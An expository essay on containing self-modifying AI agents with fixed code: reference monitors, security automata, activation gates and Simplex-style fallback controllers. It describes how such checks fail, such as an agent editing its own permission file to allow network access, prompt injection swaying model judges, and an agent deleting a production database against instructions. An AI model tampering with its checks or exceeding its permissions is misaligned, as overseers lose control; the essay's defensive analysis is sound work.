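# Fixed deterministic code as a containment layer around self-modifying AI agents

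## What stays fixed and what the agent can change

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act through tools over many steps. The model alone only takes in and returns text, but this software lets it open files, run programs, send requests over the internet and use the results to keep working for hours. Self-modifying agents can also make lasting changes to themselves by rewriting their stored notes, their instructions, their tools, the program code around the model or the model's numerical weights. Their owners therefore cannot assume that the agent running today is the same as the one that passed a test last week.

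One proposal for keeping a self-modifying agent within bounds is to surround it with ordinary program code that the agent has no permission to change, and to pass every action through that code. This code is the fixed layer. It is fixed only for the agent, and the owners can still revise it.

Programs that rewrite themselves are older than language models. EURISKO, a system of the early 1980s, stored its problem-solving rules of thumb as code that it could alter and test. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that its success depended heavily on the user, who judged the results and pruned bad changes by hand. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Owners of today's agents have no such proofs, and inspecting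 every change by hand gives up much of the benefit of automation. The fixed layer is an attempt to get some of the same protection from plain code.

### The parts of an agent

A model keeps nothing between calls and affects the world only when another program, the harness, acts on its output. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual parts of a harness as tools, sandboxes, memory, validators, permission boundaries, the loop that calls the model repeatedly, and the channels that carry results back. On each turn of the loop, the harness assembles an input from the user's request, the standing instructions and any stored notes. If the model replies with a request to run the tests, for example, the harness runs them and adds the output to the next input.

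A tool is any operation that the harness will carry out on request, from reading a file to calling a remote service. Memory is whatever survives the end of a session, often text files that the harness loads when the next one starts. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network connections the agent's code can reach.

Fu and colleagues count validators and permission boundaries as parts of the harness. Under that definition, an agent with permission to edit its whole harness can also edit the checks on itself. The harness therefore has to be divided into checks that stay fixed and prompts, loops and tool code that the agent can change.

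### What can change

Ren and colleagues describe an agent at time *t* as a pair consisting of the model's parameters θ*ₜ* and a scaffold Σ*ₜ* (their word for the harness), which comprises prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Self-improvement means that the agent itself causes an update from θ*ₜ* to θ*ₜ₊₁* or from Σ*ₜ* to Σ*ₜ₊₁*. In this notation, a fixed layer is a third component that the agent cannot update.

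Other reviews sort the changes in nearly the same way. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) divides them into changes to the model, context (instructions and memory together), tools and architecture, while *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) uses model, memory, tools and workflow. According to the 2025 survey, a self-evolving agent may contain the same components as a static one; the difference is which of them it can modify on its own.

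Stored notes are the most familiar example of something an agent can change. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts every session by loading instruction files that users write and notes that it writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. Its notes therefore affect what it does in later sessions. It can also draft an instruction file for a project or suggest improvements to an existing one. A separate audit command looks for outdated or conflicting instructions and proposes edits, but according to Anthropic's documentation, it changes no files until the user asks.

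Persistent memory is now a common product feature. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares five widely used agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT) and reports that all five have persistent memory, installable skills and some form of sandbox. A skill is a package of instructions or code that the agent loads for a particular kind of task. The comparison covers whether each feature exists, but not how freely the agent can write to it.

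Agents can also change their tools. They write small programs as they work, which Fu and colleagues distinguish from the infrastructure that the developer supplies. Saving one of these programs as a reusable skill modifies the agent, whereas a test script that disappears with the task has no lasting effect.

Edits to harness code and model weights are the most far-reaching. Surveys document them mainly in research systems, including several that rewrite their own code except for a protected core. An agent can cause changes to its weights by generating its own training examples, grading its own output or collecting experience in an environment. Ren and colleagues regard weight updates as slower but more stable, and harness updates as faster and easier to reverse. Few systems change everything at once. For example, Agent Workflow Memory, a method in the 2025 survey, updates its memory and tool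 selection but not its prompts, architecture or weights.

One good reason to let a harness change is that code written to compensate for a model's weaknesses goes out of date with the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post of April 2026, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so Anthropic's engineers added code that cleared its context. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have this habit, so the code was no longer needed. A rule such as "never send customer data outside the company" is a better candidate for the fixed layer because it still applies when the model changes.

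### Forms of the fixed layer

Six forms recur, and a single product may combine several of them:

- A permission check compares a proposed action with a list of what the agent may do, such as which folders it may write to.
- A validator examines something the agent has produced, for instance whether a configuration file has the right format or whether new code passes its tests.
- A state machine records which stage the work has reached and allows only certain moves from each stage, so that no release can precede a review.
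- A sandbox limits what the agent's code can reach at all, whatever command the agent chooses.
- A spending limit counts money, computing time or tokens (the units of text that model providers bill for) and halts the work at a ceiling.
- A stop command lets a person or another program end the run from outside, without relying on the model to comply.

Some of these checks can also serve as an activation gate, which decides whether a change the agent has made to itself takes effect. The others apply to outward actions. They work the same way whether the agent arrived at an action through a new note, a new tool or new weights, which is much of the appeal of the approach.

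All six can work as deterministic checks, meaning tests by ordinary code that always give the same verdict on the same input. The input may include a record of past events. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a monitor for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. The owner marks a company inventory as sensitive, and the rules forbid uploading sensitive files. The agent first uploads a harmless status report, and the monitor allows it. The agent then copies the inventory into the report. The monitor allows this too, since nothing has left the machine, but it changes the report's label to sensitive. When the agent repeats its first command exactly, the monitor blocks it because the report is now labeled sensitive.

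Many production harnesses do this job with a second language model that reads each proposed command and judges whether it looks safe. Sistla and colleagues accept that such a judge can assess the broad intent of a command, but they object that its verdicts remain probabilistic and that prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model reads) can influence them. Freezing the judge's weights prevents the agent from modifying it, but an owner who has tested the judge on one command still cannot be sure of its verdict on a slightly different wording.

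Deterministic code, by contrast, applies its rules predictably but cannot take purpose into account. Tether treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as if it had copied the first into the second, even when the contents are unrelated, so it sometimes blocks harmless work. Sistla and colleagues also concede that some harmful actions break no rule about files, privileges or network traffic, and that no formal check could stop them without also blocking a lot of useful work. A reasonable division of labour is for code to enforce the rules that people can state exactly, and for a model or a person to judge intent.

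Anthropic's documentation says that Claude treats its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". The client program, however, enforces rules in the settings whatever the model decides.

### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging enforcement code dates from 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it, but commercial systems could not keep those users apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out an expert panel's answer, which centres on the reference monitor. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson traces the idea to earlier work by Lampson and by Graham and Denning.

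The panel planned for a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run arbitrary programs, so the concept carries over easily to agents. Sistla and colleagues make almost the same assumption about their agents, that an adversary may control every command the agent issues, directly or through prompt injection.

Anderson lists three requirements for the mechanism: it must be tamper-proof, it must always be invoked, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second volume of the study equates being able to do this with being able to prove the mechanism correct. Anderson also asks for proof that nobody can circumvent the mechanism, and later accounts make this a fourth requirement, non-bypassability, which overlaps with the second. A check is always invoked if no program is exempt from it, and it is non-bypassable if no action can reach its target by another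 route.

Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell mainframe. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system to read and write data, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself was counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. As for tampering, several teams had already broken into the system. Anderson did not think more attempts would settle anything, because a team that fails to break in has shown only that it found no flaw.

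Current agents vary in how well they meet this standard. Li and colleagues found that rules in a prompt meet none of the criteria. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor on the host computer that runs on every event passing into or out of the agent, which directly addresses the invocation criterion. The design assumes that the monitor is tamper-proof and small.

### One permission file in two places

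Suppose a short program checks each action against a permission file before an agent can take it. The file's first line lets the agent edit anything in a folder named "project", and the second forbids network access. The agent cannot alter the checking program.

In the first arrangement, the permission file is inside "project". At some point the agent edits the file, perhaps maliciously or perhaps only because it is tidying up configuration files to get a failing test to pass. The checking program allows the edit because the first line permits writes inside "project". If the edit changed the second line to permit network access, the program will also allow the next network request.

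The checking program was invoked both times, and no action bypassed it. It is still short enough to verify, and it contains no error. The mechanism fails the requirement that it be tamper-proof. According to Anderson's second volume, a mechanism loses its guarantee if anyone can alter it, by program or by hand. The permission file is as much a part of the mechanism as the program that reads it, so protecting only the program is not enough.

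In the second arrangement, the file is in a folder the agent cannot write to, so the same edit fails and the ban on network access stays in place. The agent may still read the file. Sistla and colleagues likewise assume an adversary who knows all the rules but cannot change them. Moving the file only fixes tamper-proofing. If the harness also offered a tool whose actions skipped the checking program, that gap would exist in both arrangements.

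Anthropic made a similar change to its commercial hosted agent service. The first version kept the harness, the session log and the agent's working files in one container, where code that the agent generated ran alongside the credentials for outside services. The engineers considered limiting what those credentials allowed, but thought this would rely on a guess about what the model could not do with them. Instead, they moved the harness out of the container and put the credentials where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. For some services, a separate proxy now fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call. The median delay before the first output also fell by roughly 60 percent, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might never use.

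### The trusted computing base

Even in the second arrangement, the owner depends on more than a short program and a two-line file. The operating system has to refuse the write, and the harness has to send every action through the check. Both belong to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

The code that must stay fixed is usually much larger than the part people call the monitor. For Tether, Sistla and colleagues list the operating system's kernel, the software that observes each program's requests to the kernel, the driver for the temporary file system in which commands run first, the network proxy, the code that infers what a command did, and the proof checker, compiler and runtime of Lean, the language in which the rules are written. Their guarantees do not cover attacks on the kernel or escapes from the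 sandbox. This is normal practice, but it means that the third of Anderson's requirements applies to the rule engine and hardly at all to what lies beneath it. Anderson's concept also assumed that the system knows who its users are, that the premises and communication lines are secure, and that the hardware works.

### Unmodifiable, correct and right

"The agent runs inside fixed code" can mean three different things, and the evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

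The first claim is that the agent cannot modify the code. File permissions, separate machines and separate accounts support this claim, but the permission file shows how it can fail even when the program is unchanged.

The second is that the code is correct, meaning it does what its rules specify. If a programming error resets the count for a 50-dollar daily spending limit with each new task instead of each new day, an agent that starts ten tasks in a day can spend 500 dollars without tampering with anything. Proofs can help. Sistla and colleagues proved general properties of their rule language, for example that blocking an action leaves the recorded security state unchanged. But these guarantees hold only if the monitor translates the agent's real commands into the right abstract actions, and the researchers tested that translation with large numbers of generated inputs instead of proving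 it.

The third claim is that the rules are the right ones. Fifty dollars may be too much, or the harm may have nothing to do with money. In Tether, the owner addresses part of this in a separate step by stating an overall goal, such as no network access after the agent has read a sensitive file, and proving that the detailed rules achieve it. The proof cannot show that the owner chose the right goal or marked the right files as sensitive. Anderson met the same problem in 1972 and argued that a secure system must begin with a statement of its intended use, its surroundings and the threat, because the definition of "secure" depends on them. That statement is harder to keep current for a self-modifying agent, because the agent can change the tools and habits for which the owner wrote the rules.

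## What a monitor can and cannot enforce in theory

A fixed layer cannot enforce some rules even if the agent cannot modify it, its code has no bugs and the owner has chosen sensible rules. This is because observing a program as it runs reveals only some information about it. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved that the simplest kind of monitor, which follows a program step by step and halts it if the next step would break a rule, can enforce only safety properties, meaning rules that something bad never happens. Firewalls, reference monitors and most operating-system protections are monitors of this kind.

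### Halting monitors

Schneider describes a run of a program as a trace, a finite or infinite sequence of events, and the program itself as the set of all traces it can produce. A rule can be any condition on that set. A halting monitor, though, has only the events so far and the event about to happen. It has no information about later events, or about what the program would have done with other inputs. This restricts the rules it can enforce in three ways:

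- The rule has to judge each trace separately, because the monitor only ever observes one run.
- Once a finite trace breaks the rule, no continuation may repair it. The program could stop at any moment, so a monitor that lets a violation pass in the hope of a later repair may never get the repair.
- Every violation has to show after finitely many events. Otherwise the monitor never reaches a point at which it should act.

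A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Formally, let Γ be the set of traces that obey the rule, and let σ[..*i*] be the first *i* events of a trace σ. Then Γ is a safety property if every trace σ outside Γ has some *i* such that no continuation of σ[..*i*] is in Γ. For example, a ban on spending more than 50 dollars a day is a safety property, because once a payment takes the day's total to 51 dollars, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

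An owner can enforce several safety properties together by running several monitors at once, so a long rule set can consist of short, separate pieces. Halting a program early never breaks a safety property. A monitor that blocks everything therefore satisfies every safety property, so a proof that an agent obeys these properties does not show that it still does useful work.

A monitor still cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody waits more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource, which a monitor cannot enforce because time keeps passing after it halts the program. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), added that the monitor's own response has to obey the rule. A monitor that can only terminate the program therefore cannot enforce a rule that the program must write a log entry before terminating.

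A monitor also has to respond in time. Hamlen and his co-authors imagine a service that lends a resource to one program, then lends it to another once the first declares that it has finished. If the service can't revoke access, a monitor that catches the first program using the resource again is too late, because both programs already have it. An owner is in the same position when an agent reports that it no longer needs a password it has read. The owner can't enforce a rule that the report must be true, but can enforce a password change.

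### A monitor with two states

Schneider specifies safety properties with a security automaton, which consists of a set of states *Q*, a set of starting states *Q*₀, a set of possible events *I*, and a transition function δ: *Q* × *I* → 2^*Q* that gives the possible next states for each state and event. Most practical rules need at most one next state in each case, so the automaton is usually an ordinary state machine with some transitions missing. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program. Before each event, it checks whether the automaton has a transition for that event from the current state. If so, the monitor allows the event and updates the state. Otherwise, it halts the program.

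A monitor needs only two states to enforce the rule "after reading a secret file, send nothing over the network", which is close to Schneider's first example. Every run starts in *clean*, which means the agent has read no secret file, and moves to *exposed* when the agent first reads one.

| State | Reads a secret file | Sends over the network | Does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| *clean* | go to *exposed* | stay in *clean* | stay in *clean* |
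| *exposed* | stay in *exposed* | no move: halt | stay in *exposed* |

Suppose the agent requests a software package from the internet, reads a secret customer file, and then writes a summary to the local disk. The request leaves the automaton in *clean*, the read moves it to *exposed*, and the write keeps it there. The automaton has a move for every event, so the monitor allows the whole trace.

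Now suppose the agent reads the customer file, runs some tests and tries to post the test results to a web service. The read moves the automaton to *exposed* and the tests leave it there. The table has no move for a send from *exposed*, so the monitor halts the agent before anything leaves the machine.

That send may well have been harmless, since the test results need not contain anything from the customer file, but the rule depends only on the order of events. The state also never changes back from *exposed* to *clean*, so an agent that opens one secret file stays offline for the rest of the run. If the agent has persistent memory, the monitor should keep the state for as long as the agent keeps its notes, because the notes can carry the file's contents into later sessions.

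Schneider's definition allows an infinite set of states, which some rules need because they depend on a history that keeps growing. He expected rules in real systems to need only modest storage. This rule needs a single bit, and a daily spending limit needs a running total.

### Why the guarantee survives self-modification

The automaton doesn't use the program's code, so the argument that it works doesn't depend on that code either. Before the first event, the trace is empty and breaks no rule. The monitor allows an event only if the automaton has a transition for it, so the longer trace obeys the rule too. Every finite trace that gets through therefore obeys the rule. Every infinite trace does too, because an infinite trace can break a safety property only if some finite prefix of it does.

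The guarantee covers every possible sequence of events, whatever produces it. If an agent reads a secret file on Monday, rewrites its tools and retrains its model on Tuesday, and tries to send a message on Wednesday, the automaton is still in the *exposed* state and the monitor still blocks the message. The automaton does not need to be retested after these changes, because the guarantee does not depend on any facts about the agent.

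Recent systems for language-model agents rely on the same argument. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as a black box that may attempt any action, and does not model why the agent chose it.

The guarantee does rest on assumptions about the monitor and its surroundings, and self-modification makes some of them harder to satisfy.

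The monitor has to observe every relevant event. Schneider warned that the automaton captures the rule against sending only if its "send" event covers every way of sending a message, and that some of these ways may lie deep inside the system. The owner of an ordinary program can search for them once, but a self-modifying agent can write new tools, so a list of tool names goes out of date. It is safer to define the event at a point the agent cannot add to, such as the network connection of its sandbox, through which all traffic has to pass. Hamlen and colleagues distinguish a monitor that lacks computing power from one that lacks information. A more powerful monitor may solve the first problem, but no monitor can enforce a rule if the critical event is unobservable.

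The monitor also has to stay intact. Schneider requires that the program be unable to write to the automaton's state or its table of moves. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any rule set that lets the agent alter the rules or the monitor's process, as happened with the permission file in the "project" folder.

Finally, the rules have to be right. If they permit an unsafe action, the monitor will allow it every time, and the proof that the monitor enforces the rules will still hold.

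### Holding actions back

A monitor that can do more than halt a program can enforce more policies. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not. They judge such a monitor by its soundness (the resulting trace always obeys the rule) and its transparency (a trace that already obeyed the rule keeps its meaning).

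A rule that every batch of database changes must end with an audit log entry is not a safety property, because a batch that breaks the rule can be repaired by adding the entry. If a halting monitor stops the agent at the first change, it stops runs that would have ended properly. If it allows the change, the run may end without an entry. An edit automaton can hold the changes in a buffer while reporting to the agent that they succeeded, then release them all when the audit entry arrives. If the entry never arrives, the changes never reach the database. Ordinary database transactions work similarly.

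With this technique, edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. These are rules that an infinite trace obeys exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. To enforce such a rule, the monitor must be able to decide whether any given finite trace obeys it, and a program that does nothing must count as obeying it. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are transaction rules like the one above.

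The technique works only if the monitor can convincingly fake the result of an action. Ligatti and his co-authors note that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the agent to receive the reply, and then decide whether the email should have gone out. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proved a corresponding limit for agents that send email and move money. His example is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The monitor cannot take back a payment once it has gone out, but if it blocks the payment, it interferes with agents that would have confirmed it. Ray concludes that a gate in front of irreversible actions can fully enforce only safety properties, and that this holds even if the gate can substitute one action for another.

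A monitor for a self-modifying agent can use the extra power of edit automata mainly inside the sandbox, where changes to files can wait in a temporary copy until the agent has met some condition. Schneider's limit still largely applies at the boundary with the outside world, where most of the serious harm would occur.

### "The task eventually gets done"

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies the property. An agent that has made no progress in a million steps might still finish the task in the next one, so no finite trace proves a violation and the monitor has no event to stop. Halting the agent guarantees that the task fails, and inserting actions helps only if the monitor can do the task itself.

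Schneider illustrates the gap with an automaton for a seller. After a customer pays, the automaton permits the seller no action except providing the service. It cannot guarantee that the seller will provide it, because the seller may do nothing.

Owners can replace a liveness property with a bounded version, such as "take no more than 10,000 steps without finishing". This is a safety property, and a halting monitor can enforce it by stopping the agent at step 10,000. Stopping the agent limits the owner's costs but leaves the task unfinished.

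According to a theorem by Alpern and Schneider, every rule that judges traces one at a time combines a safety property and a liveness property. In the rule "Refund every cancelled order, and never refund more than the customer paid", the limit on refunds is the safety property and issuing them is the liveness property. The monitor can enforce the limit, but the owner has to test and supervise the agent to check that it issues the refunds, and do so again when the agent changes.

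### Rules that compare several runs

Many rules about confidential information are neither safety nor liveness properties, because they apply to sets of traces rather than to individual traces. Suppose an agent reads a file containing the director's salary and then sends "yes" to an outside address. One version of the agent always sends "yes". Another sends "yes" if the director earns more than 200,000 dollars and "no" otherwise. Both can produce the same trace, but only the second reveals something about the salary. To tell them apart, a monitor would need information about what the agent would have sent if the file had been different.

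*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a hyperproperty as a condition on the whole set of traces a system can produce. Its main example is noninterference, which requires that the commands of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. Checking one trace against this rule requires knowing whether the system also allows a second trace in which those commands are missing. A limit on the average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if enough others are fast.

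Self-modification is a bigger problem for keeping secrets than for safety properties. An agent that drops some of its old behaviours without gaining new ones still satisfies every safety property it satisfied before, but it may start to leak secrets. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no fixed rule for choosing among them. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A revised system that always outputs the secret bit gives the secret away every time. Yet the original could have produced every trace of the revised system, so a monitor that judges traces one by one would have no new reason to reject any of them.

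In practice, owners enforce a stricter safety property that rules out the leak. The two-state automaton stops the agent from sending anything after it reads the salary file, so its messages cannot depend on the file. But the monitor also blocks the version of the agent that always sends "yes".

Another solution is to keep the secret out of the agent's reach. Hamlen and colleagues consider a directory containing a file whose existence must stay secret. They show that no monitor of the kind discussed so far can enforce this, but that it can be enforced by rewriting the program so that its directory listings omit the file. Programs that would have ignored the file behave as before, and programs that would have reacted to it no longer see it. For a self-modifying agent, this filter belongs in the fixed layer, because the agent could later edit a filter inside its own code. Anthropic's decision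 to keep credentials in a vault outside the sandbox follows the same logic.

### Checking proposed code

Instead of monitoring an agent's actions, an owner could check each rewrite before it takes effect, as an activation gate does. Hamlen and his co-authors note that checking in advance does not slow the program down and finds problems before any harm occurs, whereas a monitor may halt a job halfway and leave someone to undo the finished part. But advance checks have a limit that monitors avoid.

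Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what a monitor can check. No checking program can correctly decide a behavioural property for every program submitted to it, unless all programs have the property or none do. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written.

No validator can always tell whether a rewrite will ever send out a secret file. For any program *M* that sends nothing itself, a rewrite could run *M* and then send the file once *M* finishes. This rewrite sends the file if and only if *M* halts, so a validator that was always right could be used to determine whether *M* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every *M*.

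A monitor can enforce a rule without predicting whether a program will break it. Hamlen and his co-authors give the example of a ban on writing to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts up. Deciding in advance whether an arbitrary program will ever write there is as hard as deciding whether it halts, but a monitor can wait until the program is about to write there and stop it. In their model, monitors can enforce everything that advance analysis can and more, because as soon as the program loads, a monitor can run any analysis that is sure to finish.

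Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, carry the limit over to gates on self-modification. Let *p* be the current agent and *q* a proposed replacement, and let *J* measure how good an agent really is. The gate *V*(*p*, *q*) always finishes and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. It is sound if it accepts only real improvements:

*V*(*p*, *q*) = 1 ⇒ *J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*)

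It is complete if it accepts all of them:

*J*(*q*) > *J*(*p*) ⇒ *V*(*p*, *q*) = 1

Moser and his co-authors prove that no gate can be both sound, meaning it accepts only replacements that perform better than the old agent, and complete, meaning it accepts every replacement that does. They have also formalized the proof for the Lean proof checker. They construct a replacement whose behaviour depends on the gate's verdict about it. If the gate accepts it, the replacement performs no better than the old agent, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects it, the replacement performs better, so the gate is incomplete. Adding randomness does not help. If a gate that flips coins gave the right answer at least two times in three on every input, an ordinary program could work through all the possible coin flips, calculate the gate's exact chance of accepting and so reach the right verdict every time,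 which the proof rules out.

This result rules out only a gate that judges every possible update correctly, and a single contrived program is enough to prove it. It does not show how often gates misjudge the updates that agents propose. It also allows for gates that make only one kind of mistake. For example, a gate that rejects every update is sound, because it never accepts a bad one. The practical question is how many good updates a sound gate can accept. An owner who mainly wants containment can tolerate quite a few wrong rejections.

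A conservative check replaces a property that code cannot always decide with a stricter one that it can. Hamlen and his co-authors list several properties that a program can always decide in advance, such as whether another program halts within 100 steps. A validator that checks for this instead of the undecidable "eventually halts" will reject programs that halt after 101 steps, but it will never admit one that runs forever. A gate for an agent could likewise require that a rewrite change only files on an approved list, or that it pass a fixed set of tests within ten minutes. Ordinary code can check both requirements. The owner must judge whether they are good stand-ins for "this rewrite is safe", and passing the tests doesn't show how the agent will behave in situations they leave out.

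Another approach, proof-carrying code, requires whoever proposes a change to supply a formal proof that the new program obeys the rule. Schneider discusses this method, which dates from the 1990s. Finding a proof may be hard, but checking one is mechanical. The gate rejects any rewrite that lacks a valid proof, including some that are safe.

Over a long series of changes, gates that estimate whether a change is dangerous do worse than gates that prove it is safe. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that, if the *n*th change is dangerous, accepts it with probability δ*ₙ*. For the total risk to stay finite over an endless series, the sum of the δ*ₙ* must be finite, so the gate must become steadily stricter. The paper proves that if δ*ₙ* falls in proportion to 1/*nᵖ* for some *p* greater than 1, the gate's chance of accepting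 a good change also shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually stops improving. A gate that proves each change is safe does not face this trade-off.

### Which rules ordinary code can check

A rule can be a safety property and still be impossible to write as a deterministic check. Ray illustrates this with an assistant that sends email and transfers money under three rules:

- Never email personal information to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
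- Never transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user has revoked access.

A violation of any of the three rules would show at a definite event. The transfer limit needs a counter for each recipient and day, plus a trustworthy clock, and the revoked-access rule needs two states. The personal information rule is different because the monitor must determine whether the text of an email contains any, and Ray assumes that only a fallible judge, such as a language model, can do that. Even if the state machine around the judge is flawless, enforcement of this rule is only as reliable as the judge's answers.

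Ray's measurements suggest that this reliability requires blocking many ordinary tasks. He had 23 models judge 132 short instructions, of which 35 were attackers' goals and the rest ordinary tasks. When he set each judge's threshold to miss at most 5 percent of the attacks, every judge had to block everything. This is probably mainly because 35 attacks were too few to certify a less strict threshold. At a target of 10 percent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed about 1 percent of the attacks and blocked 78 percent of the ordinary tasks.

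Even exact rules can become too complicated for their owner to analyse. A tool that checks whether a given rule can ever take effect would be useful, since a rule that never does is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no such tool can exist for a rule language with two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. The question becomes decidable if counters only go up and each test compares a single counter with a fixed number. This simpler language can still express spending limits, quotas and revoked access, which is a good reason to stay within it.

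Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, offers a way to sort rules before choosing how to enforce them. One axis runs from strict definitions to fuzzy ones. The other runs from hard enforcement, which is deterministic, to soft enforcement, which relies on a model and may fail. Baracaldo describes four regions of this space:

| Region | Rule and enforcement | Example |
|---|---|---|
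| Deterministic | Strict rule, hard enforcement | Code blocks words on a forbidden list |
| Stochastic | Fuzzy rule, soft enforcement | A trained classifier looks for hateful speech |
| "Pretty Please" | Strict rule, but only a prompt to enforce it | A prompt asks the agent not to change a database |
| Semi-stochastic | Model's work split into small steps, with checks and retries | Software that verifies each step of a complex instruction |

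Baracaldo considers the deterministic and stochastic regions acceptable for different kinds of rules. No deterministic test for flattery exists, for example, so a stochastic method is the best available. The mistake is to use the "Pretty Please" region, where the owner only asks the agent to follow a rule that could have been strictly enforced. Baracaldo cites a programming agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. A database's own permission system can strictly enforce the rule "This agent may not delete tables", however the agent interprets its instructions.

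Some rules that appear strict are partly fuzzy. Baracaldo classes "remove social security numbers and names" as a concrete rule that pattern matching can enforce, while Ray treats detecting personal information as a job for a fallible judge. Baracaldo is largely right about social security numbers, which have a fixed format. Names are closer to Ray's case, because pattern matching cannot determine whether "Rose" refers to a person or a flower.

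When a fuzzy rule is important enough, the owner can often replace it with a strict one. For example, the fixed layer can refuse every email to an address that is not on an approved list, rather than judge whether the email contains personal information. This check is deterministic and remains valid however the agent rewrites itself. It also blocks harmless replies to new customers, so the owner needs a quick way to add addresses, and the agent must not be able to add them itself.

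## Simple safety controllers around learning machines

Halting a program is safe only if no harm can follow. An aircraft in a dive, for example, keeps falling when its software stops. Engineers who put fixed code around controllers they could not verify therefore added a second, simpler controller that can take over. This approach, called runtime assurance, is much older than language-model agents, and one version is used in fighter jets.

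### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article called *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. In the summary by Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has four elements:

- The complex controller does the job well, but nobody can fully verify it. It may be a neural network, a large program or a person.
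- The baseline controller is simple enough to verify. It may do the job badly or not at all, as long as it keeps the system safe.
- The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can still prevent harm.
- The switching rule leaves the complex controller in charge only if the system will still be in the recoverable region afterwards. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over.

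The recoverable region excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. The switching rule therefore has to test whether the car can still stop in time.

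The rule does not have to test whether the complex controller's command is good. Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that this is often impossible to determine, but that the command is still safe to execute if the baseline controller can recover from the result. His example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has new and sophisticated normal flight software. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

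Sha also applies the idea to ordinary software. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify, but a slow one, Bubble Sort, has a proof of correctness. The fast program runs in its own virtual machine and can rearrange the list but not add, delete or change items. A short verified check then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, regardless of how the fast program works.

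To rely on such a design, engineers must verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the baseline controller or the switch, and that the baseline controller runs on time and works despite every fault they have planned for. The first condition resembles Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. Timing matters more in a car than in a file system, because a correct decision to brake is useless if it comes too late.

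### A braking rule

Suppose a learned controller is driving a car at *v* = 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fixed layer checks the car every *T* = 0.1 seconds. The car can accelerate at up to *A* = 2 m/s² and brake at *B* = 8 m/s², and the baseline controller applies the brakes.

The fixed layer has no way to predict what the learned controller will do before the next check, so it allows for the worst case, which is full acceleration. The car would then travel

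*vT* + ½*AT*² = 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m

and reach a speed of *v* + *AT* = 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes

(*v* + *AT*)² / 2*B* = 20.2² / 16 ≈ 25.50 m.

The total is 27.51 metres, so the learned controller may keep control for another interval only if the obstacle is farther away than that.

If the obstacle is 30 metres away, the learned controller keeps control. In the worst case, the car is 27.99 metres from the obstacle at the next check and moving at 20.2 m/s. At that speed the rule requires at least 28.04 metres, so the baseline controller takes over. The car stops in 25.50 metres, about 2.5 metres short of the obstacle.

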